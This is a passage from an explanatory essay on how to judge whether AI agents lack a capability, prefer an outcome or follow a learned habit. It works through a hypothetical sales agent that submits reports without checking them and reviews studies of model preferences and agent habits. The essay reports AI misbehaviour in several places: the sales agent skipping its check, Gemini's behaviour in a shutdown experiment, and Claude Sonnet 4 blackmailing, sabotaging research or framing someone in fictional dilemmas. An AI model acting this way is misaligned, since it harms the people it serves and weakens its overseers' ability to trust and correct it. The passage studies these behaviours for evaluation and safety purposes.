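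Harding and Sharadin also suggest counting any feature that stays the same in every evaluation as part of the model, and treating very complex scaffolding as creating a new model. Their approach makes it legitimate to ask what the sales agent, including its harness, can do. The answer can differ from what its weights can do, so researchers should specify which they are describing.

### Help, luck and format

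Some models succeed at a task only when the prompt includes a worked example. Under this analysis, such a model has the general ability as long as the example doesn't contain the answer. Evaluators can check for copying by changing the numbers in the query and seeing whether the answer changes correctly. Harding and Sharadin suggest that examples work partly by getting a model to attempt the intended task instead of some other one. They argue that asking for a chain of thought instead makes success more likely once the model is attempting the task. If a product's fixed prompt contains no example and users can't add one, the model may still lack the ability in that product.

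A model that succeeds in one run out of ten is harder to classify. If it tries in every run and fails nine times, under the best conditions anyone can find, it does not succeed reliably. If it tried in only one of the ten runs, its success there is very little evidence of its ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on a model's probability of solving a task. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible, and above the higher one, the model has a stable capability. A success rate of 10% would normally fall between them.

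Philosophers also disagree about whether chancy success shows ability. Anthony Kenny wrote that he could not spell "seize", because he guessed at the order of the vowels and was right half the time. He considered each correct guess a success without an ability. Mandelkern argues that ability does not require control, based on the probabilities people give to statements about chancy abilities. On that view, a lucky success could be an exercise of ability on that one occasion. But a developer deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to know how often it will succeed, so a requirement of reliability is more useful for that purpose.

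The surrounding system can also make up for unreliability. If attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts will include at least one success about 90% of the time. If a program can recognise the correct answers, the whole system is fairly reliable even though a single attempt by the model is not.

Finally, suppose the sales agent identifies the region whose total is wrong but names it in a sentence, when the grader accepts only a structured data file. If the task is to find the region, the format is a background condition, and evaluators should change it or grade the answer another way. If the task is to produce a file that the company's software can process, the format is part of the task, and an agent that can't produce it under any conditions lacks that ability. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 appeared to get worse at coding after an update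 because a superficial change in how it laid out its code caused scoring errors.

### The working definitions of 2021

OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early model for writing code, considers whether a model might write worse code than it is able to, which requires a practical definition of capability. The paper counts a model as capable of a task if it has even a latent capacity to perform it. Either of two conditions is enough to show this. The first is that researchers can get the model to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, by editing the model's internals, or by some other technique that draws on what the model already has. The second is that the model can do another task that requires performing the first. Beth Barnes, a co-author, used essentially the same definitions that year in a call for research on evaluating alignment, which concerns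 whether models do what people intend.

Misalignment is defined in terms of capability. A model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, although it can output A and can tell situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. The sales agent would be misaligned in this sense if it could do the ledger check and could recognise that the company wants it done. This would be true whether the agent favoured finishing early or had merely learned to stop at the table, so calling it misaligned does not distinguish between those two explanations.

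The 2021 definitions avoid the word "trying" but raise other difficulties. Fine-tuning might teach a skill instead of uncovering one. Harding and Sharadin treat a tuned model as a new model, so for them its success is only indirect evidence about the original, and stronger evidence the less training it took. Inferring one capability from another is also risky. Suppose an agent reliably holds back reports whose totals do not match the ledger. It seems to be comparing the totals, but it might be relying on something that accompanies a mismatch, such as a late date on the file. Even if it does compare them internally, it may be unable to state the result, just as people can act on knowledge they can't put into words.

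### Knowing what the model is trying to do

The main objection to defining capability through trying is that evaluators must already know what the model is aiming at. If they want to find out why the sales agent submitted an unchecked report, then under this definition they must look at the occasions when it tried to check. But identifying those occasions seems to require already knowing why it left the report unchecked. If the agent never tries, they have no relevant outputs, and a lack of attempts is not evidence of inability.

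The behavioural test only partly avoids this problem, because an agent that is trying but incompetent can look like one that isn't trying. An agent that tries to match account codes with region names, but is very bad at it, may give a different answer whenever someone rewords the request, and so fail the requirement to ignore irrelevant changes. Random sampling can also make answers vary, so evaluators would need many runs to compare how often each answer appears before and after a change.

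A good reply is that the definition needs only a thin notion of trying. Evaluators have to establish what a single output was directed at, but not the model's wider aims. An agent that favours short runs may still try to compare the files when that is the quickest way to finish. If its answers change when the ledger changes but not when the file's name does, that is evidence that it tried, whatever led it to try.

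Evaluators can also arrange the test so that the same action serves several possible aims. They might have the submission tool reject unchecked reports, or put the ledger in the prompt. Reliable success would then show that the agent can do the comparison, provided they have ruled out coincidence. They could conclude less from failure, because the agent might still have been aiming at something else or following a habit. Researchers studying hidden capability therefore search for conditions in which a failing model succeeds.

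When a model's behaviour doesn't settle the question, researchers can look inside the model. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* calls this the most direct way to find out whether an incidental factor is limiting performance. It also warns that information can be detectable inside a network even if it contributes little to what the network does. To show that the agent uses the ledger's figures, researchers would have to alter its internal representation of those figures and see whether the output changes.

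Another response is to define capability without reference to trying. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items, and does not diagnose a weakness from a single failed item. Capability defined this way is easier to measure, and an accident of wording or scoring is less likely to be mistaken for a weakness. But an agent that consistently declines to check the ledger would look the same as one that can't, and diagnosing the sales agent requires telling the two apart.

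Larry's case has a counterpart here, and none of these replies removes it. Harding and Sharadin imagine training that works so well that no prompt could get a model to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet they think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. They suggest using the idea of practical availability from Mandelkern and colleagues and measuring it by how probable the relevant outputs are. Whether the model counts as capable would then depend on which changes to it a claim of ability allows for. They note that even fine-tuning with no harmful purpose can easily undo current safety training. A company might reasonably call such a model incapable in its product if it keeps the weights private, but if it publishes them, it has to consider that anyone could retrain the model.

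## What it means for a model to prefer an outcome

If the sales agent can check the ledger but skips the check, it may prefer to finish early. This explanation assumes that the agent ranks a quick finish above a checked report. The agent could still prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones. When it can't have both a quick finish and an accurate report, its choice between them shows which it prefers.

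### Completeness and transitivity

Decision theorists usually require two things of a ranking. Write x ≻ y for "the agent prefers x to y" and x ~ y for "the agent is indifferent between x and y". Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, a study of the preferences of 23 language models, state the conditions this way:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes x and y, either x ≻ y, or y ≻ x, or x ~ y.
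- Transitivity: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z.

If a ranking of a finite list of outcomes meets both conditions, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that preferred outcomes always have higher numbers.

Suppose the sales agent chooses between two options at a time. It picks a full check over a spot check, a spot check over no check, and no check over a full check. These choices violate transitivity, and no set of utilities fits them, because a full check would need a higher utility than itself. They also don't indicate what the agent would choose if it had all three options at once.

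Completeness fails when an agent neither prefers one of two outcomes nor is indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent between a fast report and an accurate one, making the fast report one minute faster should make the agent prefer it. An agent with incomplete preferences might still not prefer either report.

### From choices to preferences

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on choices alone. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another is affordable reveals a preference for the first, and so shouldn't buy the second when the first is affordable. On the strictest version of this view, a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. This view is attractive for studying language models because their choices are easy to record.

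Amartya Sen, another economist, objected that we can't infer someone's preferences from their choices unless we also know what they believe. In one of his examples, an acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person accepts rather than going home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the same person goes home. Their choice between tea and going home has reversed, but their tastes needn't have changed, because the offer of cocaine gave them new information about their host. Similarly, if the sales agent believes that someone has already reconciled the spreadsheet with the ledger, it might skip the check even if it cares only about accuracy.

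A little arithmetic shows how much depends on beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models diagnose patients. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill, M the cost of missing an illness, and F the cost of a false alarm. Leaving aside the option of deferring the decision, it is better to call the patient ill when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

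If a model calls a patient ill while assigning illness a probability of 0.2, it must treat a missed illness as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it assigns a probability of 0.5, the same diagnosis shows only that it treats a missed illness as the worse error. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model for its probabilities separately before inferring how it weighs the two errors.

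Many philosophers conclude that preferences are mental states that explain choices. For Daniel Hausman, a preference is a comparison of outcomes that takes in everything the person considers relevant, and it leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs. Similarly, Dietrich and List (2012) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that preferences and beliefs are not just redescriptions of behaviour, but are as real as the unobservable things in physics, such as electrons. On this view, choices are evidence of a preference but can be misleading.

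Interpretationism is the intermediate view that a system has whatever beliefs and preferences make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used this approach to ask what ChatGPT wants. Researchers who use it don't have to find a preference inside the network first, and they assign beliefs and preferences together, so they can account for Sen's tea drinker. But two interpretations may fit equally well. An agent might leave a report unchecked because it wants to finish early, or because it wants accuracy but thinks the check is redundant. To choose between these interpretations, researchers need to see what the agent does in other situations, such as after it reads that nobody has reconciled the spreadsheet.

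### How a preference differs from a mere pattern

These theories disagree about what a preference is, but they suggest similar tests for one. A preference is about an outcome, so it should survive a change in how someone describes that outcome. It is also comparative, so the agent should usually choose differently if getting the outcome means giving up enough of the other things it values. An action matters only as a means to the outcome, so an agent that learns its usual action no longer works should drop it and try another that it knows about and can perform. A learned habit can produce the same behaviour as a preference until someone makes one of these changes.

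An agent can have a preference and still fail any one of these tests. A person may refuse to sell a family heirloom at any price, and an agent may lack the ability to find another way to reach an outcome it prefers. So passing several tests is stronger evidence for a preference than failing one is against it.

A thermostat is a weak example of something that prefers an outcome. It turns on the heating whenever its sensor reads below 20 degrees, regardless of fuel costs. If someone disconnects the heater, it keeps sending the same signal and does nothing else to keep the room warm, such as closing a window. An interpretationist might grant it one very minimal preference, but a description of the switch already predicts everything it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined improving a thermostat by letting it choose between fuels and buy from the cheapest dealer. Describing the device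 as wanting a warm room becomes more useful as it gains more ways to keep the room warm.

A model told to play a miser could pass every test for a preference. It might refuse an expensive dinner however the waiter describes it, accept a small cost to avoid a larger one, and look for a discount when someone takes away its coupon. Yet a new system prompt could turn it into a spendthrift. The tests therefore show only that the model prefers to save money under the miser prompt, and researchers would have to vary the prompt before concluding that it has this preference more generally. The narrower claim is still enough to predict what the model will do for a company that always uses the miser prompt.

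A model that always picks the first option looks consistent if the options always appear in the same order. Swapping them reverses its apparent preference. Attaching a penalty to an option doesn't change the model's answer either, unless it changes which option comes first.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found this pattern when they tested several small models. They gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price and six other features, and used the choices to estimate how much weight a model put on price and on each feature. The ratio of a feature's weight to the weight on price gives the amount the model would pay for that feature. Some small models repeatedly picked the first room whatever it offered, and some of the estimates implied that a model preferred higher prices. The researchers left the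 small models out of the main analysis because estimates for them would have meant little.

Three larger models traded features against price. Their choices put the value of access to the hotel's club at about HK$1,870 a night for Llama 3.3 70B, HK$1,350 for GPT-4o and HK$850 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with HK$437 in an earlier study of human guests. But when the researchers cut the part of the description that listed the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's figure fell to about HK$860. Some fall would be reasonable, because the cut text gave real information about the club. The researchers suspect the description's length also mattered, but their experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of the information.

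The models also chose differently for different guests. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheapest room every time. This is poor evidence of unstable preferences, because the prompt asked the models to choose on a user's behalf, and a good assistant's choices should change with the user.

### *Utility Engineering* and its critics

Mazeika and colleagues looked for a preference ranking that covers almost any outcome. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they showed each pair in both orders.

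They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. If μ is the average and σ² the variance, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose x half the time. The better these predictions match the model's answers, the closer those answers come to following a single ranking.

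The fit was better for larger models. The researchers also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles like the sales agent's. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. A model that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. This is good evidence that the largest models' answers were transitive.

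The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues took larger models' more decisive choices as a sign of completeness. But a complete ranking can include any amount of indifference, so it doesn't require decisive choices. A forced choice also can't distinguish indifference from the lack of a settled comparison, because both may lead to an even split between A and B.

In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. This links the ranking to answers in a different format, but not to what an agent would do, because the models only had to state a choice.

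In the most widely discussed result, Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of saving different numbers of people and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. One reader reran the comparison with the released code and found a rate of about six American lives per Japanese life, which fell to fewer than two when the question spelled out that the people in the rejected option would die. The original question could be read as asking which news would be more welcome, and a model might answer that differently from a question about whom to save.

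### What happens when a model may answer "neither"

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the same result by changing the available answers. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. The four-point scale forced it to lean one way, and it favoured some countries over others. The five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose that answer in every comparison.

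The most obvious explanation for the hierarchy is that the forced choice created it. GPT-4o may have had no preference, and small effects of wording or training data may have decided its answer when it had to give one. Another possibility is that "No preference" is a trained reply that masks a slight preference, since developers train models to avoid ranking people by nationality. Varying the number of people each option saves would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that values all lives equally should stop choosing the neutral answer when one option saves more people.

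Always answering "A" is similarly hard to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often favoured the letter A when it had no clear preference between two options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders of the options turns "always A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other answers much better. The averaging is sensible, but the better fit doesn't show that the letter expresses anything, because removing a meaningless bias towards one letter would also improve the fit.

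The two studies also seem to disagree about how much the presentation of a question matters. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long coding tasks, and found that each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions and found that reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

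Both findings can be right. A list that runs from a kayak to an asteroid strike contains many easy comparisons, which can keep the overall correlation high even if the answers to close ones reverse. Models may therefore have stable rankings of very different outcomes, while the format of the question determines many of the close calls. Such a ranking could explain why an agent avoids destroying a company's files, but it is less useful for explaining how the agent chooses between a quick report and a slightly better one.

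### Gaps between stated and revealed preferences

A model's stated preference, the answer it gives when asked what it favours, can differ from its revealed preference, which is inferred from its choices. For example, the sales agent might state that accuracy matters more than speed but still submit every report unchecked. Several studies have looked for such differences.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about principles, each with several concrete scenarios. They asked each general question in ten wordings, measured how often the model chose a given principle, and compared that rate with its choices in the scenarios. The average difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

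Some of these differences aren't contradictions. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of its scenarios involves sacrificing two. Someone could consistently accept the first and reject the second. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, but in the scenario the model has to choose a partner itself. The answer to the general question is a belief about other people, so it isn't a stated preference.

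*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the gap between the values a model states and the values its choices imply depends on the answers it may give. The researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and inferred a second ranking of the same values from the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. In some versions, the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings and measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated.

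| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removes comparisons on which a model has no firm view, so the remaining ranking predicts its choices better. When the dilemmas allow neutral answers too, many models choose them so often that few decisions are left to rank. The low agreement in the last row therefore comes from having too little to compare, and isn't evidence that these models act against their stated values.

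Yamin and colleagues asked models about the costs behind their own diagnoses rather than about abstract values. They tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. The models' reported costs predicted between 24% and 60% of their decisions, while costs inferred from the decisions predicted between 61% and 82%.

The inferred penalties had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions, but a good fit doesn't guarantee a preference either. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a fixed habit of deferring would fit a ranking in which deferral carries almost no penalty. More importantly, when the researchers added the correct probability of illness to the prompt, the models deferred less and the inferred penalties changed. New information about a patient should change a model's belief about that patient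 without changing how bad it considers a missed illness. Either the models' preferences depended on how the prompt presented the uncertainty, or their choices didn't come from separate beliefs and preferences.

Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of values into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. Agreement between the ranking and the model's choices rose for a few models and fell for many others, including all the Claude models. A developer who asks the sales agent about its priorities, or instructs it to follow them, may therefore learn little about why it submits early.

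### Do present models have preferences at all?

Even if a model gave perfectly transitive answers in every format, a sceptic could still doubt that it has preferences. A hotel guide that scores every hotel also ranks them completely and transitively, but it has no preference about where people stay. Language models learn from text by people who do have preferences, so we should expect their answers to show an orderly ranking. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that shared training data explains why larger models have similar utilities. And if the same weights can produce both a miser and a spendthrift, it seems arbitrary to credit the model with either character's preferences.

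Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons. They ask a question because they want to know something and believe the hearer may know it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if certain intentions lay behind them, which models can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model's output "I prefer accuracy" doesn't express a preference.

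There are good replies to much of this. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the idea that models only pass on what people have written, as photocopiers do. They argue that this idea can account for new text, which can inherit its meaning from old text, but has more trouble when a model seems to use a new name for a new thing. The origin of a preference also matters less than the sceptic suggests, since people acquire many of their preferences from parents and neighbours, and we still use those preferences to explain what people do.

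The hotel guide is a poor comparison for an agent because the guide never acts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore consider a model's dispositions to act as well as its internal representations. If the sales agent shortened its runs by any available means, but stopped when the drawbacks grew, a preference for short runs would predict its behaviour in untested cases. The agent could have this kind of preference without having feelings or meaning anything by its words.

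This reply explains what would count as a preference, but most of the evidence so far comes from questionnaires, which can't show whether an agent switches to new means of reaching an outcome. Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment comes closer, since under the original instructions Gemini complied far more often after it had submitted its answers. Both a preference for completing the task and a learned rule of submitting any finished answers before doing anything else predict this difference.

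## What it means for a model to have a learned tendency

A tendency is a learned regularity in behaviour that persists whether or not it brings about any particular outcome. It may have begun because of an outcome, such as a reward in training, but it no longer depends on one. If Gemini followed a learned rule of submitting finished answers first, it had a tendency. The sales agent would be following a tendency if it still submitted after a table when submitting achieved nothing. Tendencies can also be useful, since an agent that opened the ledger after every table, even when it didn't need to, would rarely send out a wrong total.

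The definition suggests a test, which psychologists developed with rats. They remove the value of the outcome and check whether the behaviour stops.

### Outcome devaluation in rats

According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and the animal's response to it. On this theory, a rat that gets food for pressing a lever will then press whenever it sees the lever, without needing to expect food. Another theory is that the rat presses because it expects food and wants it. Both theories predict the same behaviour as long as the rat wants the food.

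Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate them:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind, whether or not they pressed.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, by making the rats ill after they ate it. A control group acquired an aversion to the other food.
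3. Both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food.
4. In a final test, the lever worked again, and the experimenters confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

In the third step, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because the control rats had been ill too. Pressing also no longer delivered the food, so the rats weren't reacting to an unpleasant result of each press. They must have used what they knew about the lever's outcome and how much they now valued it. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed.

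*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that, after long training, keep pressing a lever out of habit even though they would refuse the food. In one common procedure, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit. In another, rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone, and only around half of the tones brought any. Their pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewards, but a habit formed when every tone brought food. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the reward is predictable. A surprising reward or a change of surroundings can make habitual behaviour goal-directed again.

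A rat that keeps pressing the lever does not always have a habit, because the devaluation may have failed. One useful check is whether the rat visits the food tray less. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats visited the tray less but kept pressing the lever, so the food had clearly lost value for them. Even a successful devaluation may take time to affect an action. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, recount experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking sugar water but pressed less for it only after tasting it again. Other experiments found an effect without the second taste.

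Poor knowledge of consequences can look like a habit too. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who kept responding for outcomes they had been told were worthless. The patients also knew less than healthy people about which response earned which outcome, so they may have had unusually strong habits or been unable to use consequences to guide their actions.

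### A devaluation test for an agent

Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of the test for language-model agents. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly, and an identical copy at length, to earn rewards by responding to cues. They would then make one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting its reward to zero, unannounced, in a separate phase. The agent would get no feedback during the test. If a habit causes the continued responding, only the copy with long training should keep responding, and its knowledge of what each response earns should be intact. Silencing the internal pathway from cue to response should then make it stop. If the agent is instead poor at using consequences to control its actions, both copies should keep responding and have poor knowledge of what each response earns, and silencing the pathway should not stop them.

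Schulz and Scheuber have not run this experiment, and nobody else appears to have run a full devaluation test on a language-model agent. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) lists devaluation among the tests psychologists use on people, but its experiments measure whether models use the capabilities they have.

For the sales agent, the suspected cue is a finished table. Submitting has two obvious outcomes: the company receives a report, and the run ends. The developers could start the agent with the table already in its context, along with a message that the company has cancelled the report and that the run will last ten more steps regardless. The company would then have no use for the report, and submitting would no longer end the run, so the agent would lose both reasons to submit. The developers would record only the agent's next action, so that it couldn't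 learn from the result. An agent that submits for the sake of either outcome should stop submitting, while one with a learned tendency to submit after a table should continue.

Acting on the message is itself a skill, so an agent without the habit might still submit because it overlooked the message or couldn't work out what it implied. Developers also train models to follow instructions, so an agent that normally submits out of habit might treat "cancelled" as an order to stop. Changing the reward without telling the agent avoids this problem, but the extra training could alter the habit.

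The developers could run a check like the one with the food tray by sending the same message when the report is a paragraph of prose. If the agent holds back the prose report but submits the table, it can use the message, and the table probably triggers the submission. Even then, the agent might be submitting the table for an outcome nobody thought to remove, such as leaving a complete record. Researchers can't devalue every possible outcome, so continued behaviour is evidence only against the preferences they have tested.

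### The nearest experiments so far

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, changed the task instead of the value of an outcome. They took moments from recorded runs and replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong, leaving the rest of the context unchanged. They then counted how often seven models still took the recorded action before, during and after fine-tuning on example runs in simulated environments.

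In a household-chores environment, the rate of repeating the action rose from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B. The researchers counted unreadable replies as not repeating the action, so the low starting rates do not show that the models obeyed the new task. Part of the increase may come from learning the reply format. But Ministral-8B's rate was only 14.0% after 20 of the 800 training steps, and learning the format seems less likely to explain the rise after that.

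One reported case resembles a habit quite closely. Qwen3-8B was trained on examples that began by restating the task. When given a new task, to put two phones in a safe, it restated the task correctly and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. The model had the relevant information, although this does not prove that it could use that information to plan.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with "xxxx" and allowed models to ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its replies in the household environment. It acted 99.7% of the time when its recent steps suggested a particular next action, and 28.9% when they left a choice open. Some of these actions may have been reasonable guesses about what the user wanted, so they are weaker evidence of a tendency than repeating an action that conflicts with a clear task.

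Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether an agent would be drawn to a normally useful object when that object had no use. GPT-OSS-20B moved through mazes towards a goal. In mazes where it needed a key to open a door, it always collected the key. In mazes with a key but no door, it collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. This is at most a weak tendency, because the agent ignored the key in most runs and picked it up automatically whenever it crossed the key's square. Even random mistakes would often bring it closer to the key.

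### Where tendencies come from

In pre-training, a model learns to produce steps in the order they usually appear in, regardless of what they achieve. Fine-tuning on example runs works the same way. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that chooses a product's colour and size and then buys it. A model can predict the purchase by checking the product against the user's request, or by learning that a purchase follows once every option has been selected. Both methods fit the example equally well, but only the first would detect the mismatch if the user had asked for another colour.

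As fine-tuning progressed, the models' attention to the words of the task generally fell, while attention to the latest observation rose. Attention here measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. Liu and colleagues then added a training penalty that applied when changing the task made too little difference to the probability of the recorded response. On unfamiliar tasks, this raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate from 42.5% to 47.6%. Training that makes a model's responses depend more on the task can evidently make it less prone to this failure.

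A model's context is another source of tendencies. Language models readily continue patterns in their context, and during a long run much of that context records the agent's own actions, so the agent can start to imitate itself.

Reinforcement learning can also create tendencies, much as Thorndike described. If the reward depended on the result of a whole run and the sales agent's totals were usually right, training would also have reinforced submitting them unchecked. But rewards can also teach a model to anticipate outcomes, just as rewarded rats learn what a lever delivers. We therefore can't tell whether a behaviour is a tendency or a preference just from knowing that it came from reinforcement.

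### Greedy choices and copied actions

Copying and reward-seeking both appear in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which tested Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on multi-armed bandit tasks. In the main version, the model has 50 button presses to collect as much reward as it can. Each button gives random rewards around its own hidden average. The model has to try enough buttons to find a good one, but each press on a poor button reduces the total reward it can collect.

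The models were greedy, settling early on the best of the few buttons they had tried. With 10 buttons and a chain of thought, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without a chain of thought, every model tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried just 45%.

To study copying, Schmied and colleagues wrote histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times in a row. They found a frequency bias in the 2B model, which chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even though its reward might be low. The 27B model did so 14% of the time. They suggest that the bias comes from pre-training on text. The difference between the models shows that capability can affect a tendency, since a model that compares rewards poorly may have little basis for choosing except the pattern of past choices.

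In a third experiment, they told the 27B model to use the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has tried less. The model had to calculate the scores and press the button with the highest one. The model identified the right button in its reasoning 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap.

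The gap makes it unlikely that most of the bad choices happened because the model couldn't do the calculation. But it does not show that greediness is a tendency in the sense used here. Greedy choices depend on payouts, so they are sensitive to outcomes, and a preference for known rewards could produce them. Frequency bias is a better candidate for a tendency, because the action the model copies need not pay well.

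Schmied and colleagues next trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning on the bandit tasks. The share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12%. In histories with at most ten repetitions, it chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but the bias remained strong in histories with many repetitions. Adding a reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Making the models try every button at the start helped most. The 27B model then performed almost as well as UCB, which shows that it could choose well once it had enough information that it did not gather by itself.

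These models are small and old by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's leading agents, but there is more recent evidence for the broader pattern. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents in simple grid worlds often represent information about their situation more reliably than they act on it. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision and forced the agent to act, its action followed the inserted reasoning. The paper notes that its measurements alone do not identify the cause of each failure.

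### Narrow and broad effects of training

Training can produce a behaviour in only one type of situation or much more widely. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took such an action in 22% of tests on average.

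Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the answers also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples, with 85 million tokens, brought it to about 1%.

An equally large improvement came from training on just 3 million tokens of quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. In a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, the model trained on these examples also did better than the models trained on the test-like dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a good deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the rate was 19%.

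In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

Narrow training can leave a learned tendency in place, as the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues think models revert to patterns from pre-training where safety training leaves gaps, including patterns from science-fiction stories about badly behaved AIs. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

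A behaviour that appears only in situations like those in training looks like a habit that depends on a cue. Bouton reports that a change of surroundings weakens habits more than it weakens goal-directed actions. A behaviour that appears widely may be either a preference or a broad tendency. Kutasov and colleagues measured how far good behaviour spread, but did not test whether it depended on a particular outcome. They also say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

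This suggests that adding only examples of checking the ledger before a sales report may not be enough to fix the sales agent. The agent might learn to check sales reports but still submit payroll reports unchecked. Varied examples that explain why checking matters would probably work better, and the developers should test the agent on reports unlike those in the training data.

### The word "propensity"

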